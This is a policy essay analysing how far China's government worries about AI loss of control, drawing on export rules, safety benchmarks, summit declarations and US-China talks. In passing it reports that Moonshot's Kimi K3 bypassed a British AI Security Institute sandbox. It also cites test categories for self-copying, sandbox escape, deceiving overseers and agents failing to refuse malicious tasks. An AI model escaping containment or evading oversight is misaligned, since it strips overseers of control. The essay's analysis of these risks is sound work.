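Chinese companies have kept publishing their strongest models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* remarks that American companies keep even their trailing models closed, while China apparently shares its best with everyone. One reason is that chips are scarce, and a company that publishes a model does not have to supply all of its users' computing power while it trains the next one.

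The nearest thing to a legal limit is the draft of 16 October 2026 on technology exports. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that it would ban the export of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes (isolated test environments) or copying itself. Safety researchers test for the same abilities. But the ban would apply only to exports, and only to technology that is not already public. A company could still build and run a self-copying system in China, where it would be just as likely to escape.

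The commerce ministry says it wants to keep non-state actors and other malicious users from attacking critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, according to The Straits Times. A government can fear this kind of misuse without worrying that AI will act on its own.

Other large models would need only a licence, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. Colville expects the ministry to monitor releases more than obstruct them, although he notes it could later use the system to delay or block them. So far, the only duty in force is to register transfers of the listed technologies before export. It covers deals such as sales and licences to foreign companies.

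Some details make it unlikely that the draft is mainly a response to danger. Safety performance is one of the measures on which a top-ten model would need a licence, and a regulator who feared dangerous models would hardly single out the safest ones. ChinaTalk also points out that companies now have a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final, because the rules exempt models that are already public, whereas a worried regulator would want companies to wait. The threshold for computing power also would not have covered any Chinese model released by 20 October, since the largest had used about a fifth of that amount.

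China may place stricter limits on open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says officials may introduce "tiered governance", which would treat models differently according to their risk. Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a similar system, with a permanent centre to assess open models. According to Concordia AI, they think regulation is not yet urgent but could quickly become so. They also say that China lacks adequate ways to assess these models' risks or track where they spread.

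The draft is evidence against the simplest version of the positioning view, since a government that only wanted customers abroad would not add paperwork to its most popular export. But it is also only weak evidence of fear, because the automatic licences keep the burden low.

### What developers test and publish

Chinese companies could test for dangerous abilities without a government order, as some American ones do. But they mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which is based on conversations around the Shanghai conference. It also says the authorities still focus mainly on information security and content, and less on catastrophic misuse or runaway AI. Several people in those conversations partly blamed American chip controls, saying they leave companies with less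 computing power for testing. That may be true, but companies still decide how much of the computing power they have to use for testing.

At the end of 2025, no leading Chinese company had published a policy stating which dangerous abilities would make it stop developing or releasing a model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does not compete to sell frontier models, had done so. Its researchers set "red lines" at which developers should suspend work and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. None of the models they assessed in 2025 crossed a red line, but those models are now more than a year old.

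The state's own testing is a good guide to official priorities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs a safety benchmark, but the results it published during 2025 covered only invented facts and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it added frontier risks to the benchmark, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI writes that it is unclear when CAICT will test for all the new risks and publish the results.

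CAICT's first results for 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. One would expect this, since regulators have checked the content the industry's products generate for years but have only begun to check the actions those products take.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes an AI safety report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very capable AI could escape human control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. This priority ranking fits Kyle Chan's view that Chinese policymakers believe in the danger but expect it much later, and is hard to reconcile with the idea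 that officials are already very frightened. A think tank that wanted to please foreign safety researchers would probably have ranked the problem higher.

Concordia AI runs the closest thing in China to an independent safety index. Its monitor began in 2025 with models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* explains that the monitor exists because developers assess their own models without a common standard or independent verification.

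In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*). These results show that two years of Chinese frameworks had not brought a clear improvement on the danger that Xi named in July. They are not evidence that Chinese companies are unusually careless, because the monitor also covers Western developers.

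Some companies have begun to do more. Thirteen companies signed commitments on agent safety in February 2026. Concordia AI's later briefings cover a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks, and a new safety department at ByteDance. According to Thorbecke, Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, co-authored a paper that calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy". A staged release makes some customers wait for the model, so it is stronger evidence of concern than a promise, although it is better evidence of the company's concerns than of the government's.

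A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also bypassed a sandbox from Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, researchers told Reuters. Moonshot did not respond to questions. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. By then the warning applied to Chinese developers as well as American ones. If regulators had made Moonshot investigate and publish the results, they would have given the kind of costly signal missing from the record so far.

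### AI Plus and the push to deploy

Meanwhile, the government's AI Plus programme promotes AI in factories, hospitals, schools, consumer products and government offices. Its target is for "new-generation intelligent devices and AI agents" to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to Mint. Regulators see a risk of "operational loss of control" in such agents.

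The AI Plus target for agents is fairly strong evidence that the government does not expect to lose control of AI soon, because a government that did would probably not set one. It is weaker evidence against fear of a more distant danger. An agent that fills in hospital forms is much less capable than a frontier model, so officials could reasonably promote such agents while worrying about frontier models. Widespread use would still make a later accident worse, since more hospitals and offices would depend on the systems that failed.

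AI Plus provides little evidence about positioning, because China would want the economic growth even if the United States did not exist. It fits the third explanation more easily. Content rules apply to public AI services even as the programme spreads them, so the Party can have many more chatbots and still restrict the topics they cover.

Chinese officials and industry figures deny that they have to choose between speed and safety. Lu Wei, of an industry association that the internet regulator supervises, told Mint that strong security "safeguards innovation". Content rules provide some evidence for this. Mint cites Matt Sheehan's view that testing requirements delayed some launches and drove some companies away from generative AI at first, but that Chinese companies remained competitive. By July 2026 the American think tank CSIS put Chinese models only months behind the best American ones.

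That success makes the lack of binding tests for frontier risks more significant. Officials know from experience that they can make developers test a model before launch without ruining the industry. They accepted that burden on the industry in 2023 to control what chatbots write, but they have not yet publicly accepted a similar one to find out whether a model can copy itself or help build a weapon. Judging by the domestic evidence, political control is a higher priority for them than preventing runaway AI.

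Some in the industry think that only American companies face the danger for now. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. If officials think the same way, they will wait to impose burdensome limits until Chinese models are as dangerous as American ones, and by then there may be less time to write them.

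## Evidence from what China has agreed to and refused abroad

Chinese officials can put off domestic rules that would burden their companies, but when other governments have presented them with a specific text, they have had to sign or decline. Few of China's signatures have required it to give something up, so those few and the refusals matter more than the number of declarations it has signed.

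| Occasion | What it asked of governments | What China did | What China gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Use military AI responsibly | Endorsed the call to action, as the United States did | Nothing specific |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Recognise the risk of catastrophic harm and study it together | Signed | Nothing specific |
| Talks with the United States, Geneva, May 2024 | Discuss the risks of AI | Attended | Very little |
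| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | Attended, but did not sign the ministers' statement | Nothing |
| Summit on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Follow a more detailed "blueprint" for military AI | Did not endorse it | Nothing |
| Biden–Xi meeting, Lima, November 2024 | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Agreed | The option of automating that decision |
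| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | Support open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed; the United States and Britain did not | Nothing |
| Summit on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Take practical steps towards responsible military use | Did not endorse them, and neither did the United States | Nothing |
| AI summit, Delhi, February 2026 | Cooperate voluntarily on access and trustworthy AI | Endorsed the declaration, as the United States did | Nothing |

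### From Bletchley to Seoul

Taken alone, the Bletchley Declaration is some of the best evidence that China's government shares the scientists' concern. Its signatories accepted that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a possible source of risk. None of China's four main texts is as explicit on either point. By signing, China's government endorsed both the second and third elements of the shared-threat framing.

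The signatories promised very little. They agreed to identify risks together and to write policies that could differ with national circumstances, so a government could sign without changing any of its domestic rules. The British hosts also had a large part in the wording, so the 2023 Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier, better shows what Chinese officials write when they draft a text themselves.

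On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of mostly Western governments backed plans to test new models before release. China was not in the group, but the British government had described the meeting as one for like-minded countries, so China's absence is weak evidence of what Beijing would have accepted.

In a statement six months later, ministers in Seoul went somewhat further and asked governments to help work out thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developers took steps to reduce them. Their examples included models that could help people without state backing make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the statement, but China, which had sent a delegation, did not.

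The Seoul statement was no more binding than the Bletchley one, so China avoided no legal obligation by refusing it. Chinese officials may have objected to a process run by American allies, or to some other part of the wording. But both in Seoul and in the companies' commitments of December 2024, the Chinese side accepted that advanced AI is dangerous and stopped short of defining an unacceptable level of risk. The government did let Zhipu promise such limits for its own models at the Seoul summit.

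### Talks with the Biden administration

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a "modest deliverable" because neither side had made the form or content of the talks clear. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024.

According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting was a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts led by a White House official, Tarun Chhabra, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science ministry, economic planners, internet regulator and industry ministry played a supporting role. It compares the Chinese approach to earlier climate talks, which were partly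 about keeping relations with Washington steady. The Americans treated AI as a matter of national security and technology.

A government that mainly feared runaway AI would probably have put its engineers forward, although foreign ministries lead most first meetings between rivals and Chinese diplomats can seldom let technical staff speak without them. In its public account of the meeting, China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

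When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar pledge in 2022, so only Xi made a new concession. It is the only commitment in China's record up to early 2026 that rules out a particular military use of AI.

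Xi may have given up little by agreeing with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Communist Party insists on personal and political command of the armed forces, and its leader would probably not hand that decision to a machine even without the pledge. If "control" chiefly means the Party's control, Xi conceded nothing. Nobody can verify the pledge, and it covers only the decision itself. AI could still sort the radar data and recommend a response, and a commander with a few minutes to decide might have little else to go on.

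The sentence was still useful, because each government can now remind the other of it. But it is weak evidence about fear of AI in general, since a leader could want humans to control nuclear weapons while thinking that chatbots and coding agents will never escape anyone's control.

### Paris, Delhi and the declarations on military AI

China signed the statement at the Paris summit of February 2025, and the United States and Britain refused. This does not show that China was the most safety-minded of the three. The statement was mostly about access, sustainability and jobs, subjects on which China had nothing to lose, and the British government said it declined partly because the statement did not deal well enough with harder questions of national security.

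In his Paris speech, US Vice President JD Vance accused authoritarian regimes of using AI to control their citizens and of subsidising cheap technology for export. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) reports the reply from Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said that China takes AI safety and security seriously and, in the same answer, that it supports its companies' innovation. The United States had refused to sign the summit's declaration, which let China appear cooperative without giving anything up.

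A year later in Delhi, both countries endorsed a declaration that more than eighty governments could accept because everything in it was voluntary.

China stopped endorsing international texts on military AI as they became more detailed. It endorsed the general call to action at The Hague in 2023, but not the blueprint that about sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed in Seoul in September 2024. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither China nor the United States was among them. The American refusal makes China's harder to interpret, because each government may be unwilling to restrict its own forces while the other's remain unrestricted.

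Chinese diplomats have made one proposal of their own in this field. In 2018, at UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, they said that China would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. They defined such weapons narrowly, as machines that nobody can stop once they have started and that teach themselves abilities beyond what people expected. This definition fairly describes loss of control, five years before the 2023 Initiative. But no military would want a weapon like that, so the ban would not affect any real programme.

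### The slowdown that Amodei proposed

The hardest case to interpret is China's reaction in September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies said that frontier AI development should slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued this in an essay published on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Guo was asked about it in Beijing two days later and, according to English-language reports, condemned "fearmongering". A government that speaks of humanity's common fate looks insincere if it dismisses a warning about that fate as fearmongering.

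Guo's Chinese wording was a little different. The Russian agency Sputnik carried both the question and the answer. In its account, he said that the development of AI bears on the common well-being of all humanity, and that everyone should work together to make it open, inclusive and beneficial. He also said that spreading "all kinds of threat narratives" (*weixie xushi*), engaging in confrontation and competing maliciously would only disrupt global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest.

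The official English version, in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), is "fear-mongering". The Chinese phrase doesn't specify the threat. It could be AI, in which case Guo was dismissing the scientists' concern. It could also be China, since Chinese officials have complained for decades about foreigners spreading what they call the "China threat theory".

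The question he was answering makes the second reading more likely. In Sputnik's version, the reporter mentioned the call to slow down and then quoted a claim that China's advantage in AI could endanger American national security. State television, in a report relayed by Yicai, said only that a reporter had asked about American AI companies' claims that China's AI threatens the United States, so a Chinese viewer would not have learned that anyone had proposed a slowdown. Xinhua's Chinese headline, though, used the phrase "AI threat narratives", which could fit either reading.

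The spokesman did not mention slower development, so he did not reject it. He also spoke of humanity's "well-being", whereas the 2023 Initiative uses the word "fate", and he gave no sign of sharing the worry that had led Amodei to write. He answered another question at the same briefing by promoting a community with a shared future in cyberspace, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026), which carries a report by the Spanish agency EFE.

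### What the reaction can and cannot show

Amodei had given Chinese officials good reason to dislike his essay. OhmyNews explains that he argued American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of China, because beyond that point projects linked to the Communist Party would take the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation. Altman and Musk had endorsed the slower pace without saying whether they agreed about the chips.

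In Beijing's view, as described by Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, the United States is asking China for help with frontier safety while denying it the computing power to reach the frontier. "What exactly does that cooperation look like?" Lee asked, as quoted by the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026).

A country that is behind can reject such terms whatever it thinks of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 10 per cent chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and think that a joint slowdown would reduce it to 6 per cent. If the chip controls stayed in place, the slowdown would also cut China's chance of catching up from 50 per cent to 20. Call the badness of the catastrophe *L* and the value of catching up *V*. The leaders would gain 0.04*L* and lose 0.30*V*,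 so they should accept only if

*L* > 7.5*V*

Leaders who thought the harm of a catastrophe was five times the benefit of catching up would refuse, and so would leaders who saw no danger at all. Nobody has offered China a deal in which Washington also lifts the chip controls, but suppose that under such a deal China's chance of catching up fell only to 45 per cent. The condition for accepting would then be *L* > 1.25*V*. The worried leaders would accept and the unworried ones would still refuse, so an observer could learn something from their answer about how worried they were.

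Given the reaction, Chinese leaders probably do not believe there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone on Earth will die. Anyone who did would, in the example, put *L* at far more than 7.5 times *V* and accept almost any slowdown that worked. Chinese leaders could still think that a slowdown agreed with Washington would not work, because the Americans would cheat. If they expected it to reduce the risk by one percentage point instead of four, *L* would have to be 30 times *V* before they accepted.

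One part of the plan would have suited China, because Chinese companies could catch up if American companies slowed down by as much as their lead. A government interested only in winning had every reason to welcome that part and keep quiet about the rest. State newspapers instead attacked the essay as a plan for containment, and OhmyNews concludes that China objected more to American companies writing the rule than to a speed limit as such. That seems about right for the newspapers, but it is too generous to the ministry, since Guo could have said that China would discuss a slower pace on equal terms and did not.

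No government asked China to slow down either. Donald Trump called advocates of regulation "negative forces", according to EFE, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that he saw the warnings as a conspiracy to help China. For a few days, both he and the Chinese state press considered the slowdown a trick, though the Chinese press thought China was the target.

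China meanwhile remained open to talks with the United States. Four days before Amodei's essay, American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and threatened countermeasures. In the same reply, OhmyNews reports, the ministry recalled that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI and said that China was willing to have them. On 15 September Guo added that no country or company could solve the problem alone.

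### One dialogue under two names

China and the United States agreed to hold talks about AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Guo announced the agreement on 19 May and described the countries as "two leading AI powers" that had to improve governance and promote development together (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The two governments decided what form the talks would take during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

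In separate texts, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com quotes the two passages side by side, and they are nearly the same apart from the name. In both, the governments say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and they promise a bilateral channel for incidents. The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November 2026 and the Chinese "in" November.

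The two governments had agreed to discuss the same subject, and the difference in wording doesn't show how worried either of them is. Trump prefers to call AI of every kind "super intelligence". Scientists use almost the same word for a machine far more capable than any human, which many of them fear. An English reader could therefore mistake the American text for an agreement about the gravest danger and the Chinese text for an attempt to weaken it.

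The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Chinese officials neither confirmed nor denied this. The ministry replied that China "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*) and then kept using its own.

Neither text requires anyone to report anything. It is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the summit, the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Such a system might exclude a model that escaped from a laboratory and did no harm, although engineers in the other country would badly want to know about it. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on communication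 between their armed forces in a crisis (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

China gave up nothing by agreeing to the channel, but it would have to give something up to use it. If a Chinese model broke into a foreign network, an official in Beijing would have to decide within hours whether to tell Washington. Doing so would reveal a weakness in a Chinese company, which Washington might use as an argument for more export controls. A single such call would therefore be better evidence that China fears AI than everything in the table above. American officials would face the same choice about their own companies.

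The Americans were at least as keen to keep the dialogue narrow. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Before the summit Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "China's position" was the same, according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. He did not say how, so Trump could be right that neither side wanted new limits.

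### Shenzhen and after

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who had negotiated the channel, gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in New York on 10 November, a week before he and Trump travelled to Shenzhen for the APEC summit. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He added that Americans should have no illusions about how far the two countries differ.

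An exchange on testing would have gone further than anything in the September texts. It would also have covered pre-release tests for dangerous abilities, the weakest part of China's domestic record. Chinese officials would have had to develop testing methods to share, or send people from the Shanghai AI Laboratory who already have them.

Six days after Bessent's speech, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. This was one of the measures Amodei had asked for. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened to retaliate.

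Xi and Trump met on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) summarises the Chinese account, in which Xi asked for more communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI. Coordination, if meant seriously, would go one step beyond exchanging views. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough. The economist Alicia García Herrero told the newspaper that China badly needed to stop the spiral of export controls. Talking about AI risk is one of the easier ways to keep an American president friendly, so Xi had a reason to raise it whether or not he was worried about it.

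The most concrete result was disclosed a day later, and only by the US side, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

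The first version would be a serious restriction. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that the Chinese army has wanted to use AI to decide and act faster than its enemies, and requiring a person to approve each decision slows that down. The third version would restrict almost nothing, because no country starts a major operation without a human being involved. It would not cover drones that pick their own targets or defence systems that fire before an officer can react.

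VOA also reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Until Chinese officials describe it themselves, it is safer to treat it as Bessent's understanding of a conversation. In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. He did not report any exchange of testing methods, though he had looked forward to one ten days earlier.

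The two presidents expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Could China be held to its words?

China's promises may still matter even if most of them required little of it. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described how this can happen in *The Community Trap* (2001), an article about the European Union's decision to admit the countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Several member governments stood to lose from enlargement because new members would compete with them for farm subsidies and regional aid. Judging only by interests and bargaining power, we would expect those governments to have blocked it.

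But for decades the same governments had said that their community was open to every European democracy. The candidates and their supporters inside the Union quoted these statements back at them. The reluctant governments could not openly refuse without looking like hypocrites in front of partners whose trust they needed, so they gave way. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. It can happen even if no one was sincere, because people who used a principle for convenience can later find it hard to drop.

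In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which threatened to fix the leader's advantage, just as an AI slowdown might. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests by then, and the United States more than a thousand. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston argues that military interest alone does not explain why China signed, and that Chinese officials also cared about how China would look if it stayed out, especially to developing countries. China did finish a last series of tests before signing, and neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

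Something similar could happen with AI only if Chinese leaders had committed themselves in public, and they have. Xi has now said in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen that AI must always be under human control, and he would find it hard to disavow that publicly.

The commitment would also have to be clear enough for others to recognise a breach, and the case is weaker on this point. European governments could see whether Poland was a member of the Union, but nobody has defined "human control" of an AI system, and a Chinese official could say that almost any model is controlled by its developers. The nuclear promise is clearer, but outsiders cannot see a breach of it. Thresholds like those ministers discussed in Seoul would make the principle much easier to enforce, which may be one reason China did not sign.

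Someone also has to make the accusation, and China has to care what they think. Because the US president rejects global rules for AI, a complaint from Washington that China doesn't observe any would not embarrass Beijing much. Chinese scientists such as Yao and Zeng can quote Xi when they ask for stricter tests, and they have had more reason to do so since July 2026. But if the government says no, they cannot campaign publicly against it as a European opposition party could.

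Developing countries, whose good opinion China has worked hardest to win, could embarrass Beijing more than anyone else. But they mostly want the access China has promised them, and this is where entrapment is most likely to work. If Chinese officials restrict foreigners' use of China's best models, as the draft export rules of October 2026 would let them do, governments in Africa and Asia can quote Xi on openness and historical injustice. That would put pressure on China to keep publishing powerful models, including some that many safety researchers would prefer to keep closed.

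Pressure in the other direction would have to come from a few governments that care about both. China could not easily accuse Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa of trying to contain it. If one of them proposed that the WAICO Council set up a register of serious AI incidents, and quoted Xi on loss of control in the proposal, Chinese diplomats would have to explain any refusal to the audience that much of the language was written for.
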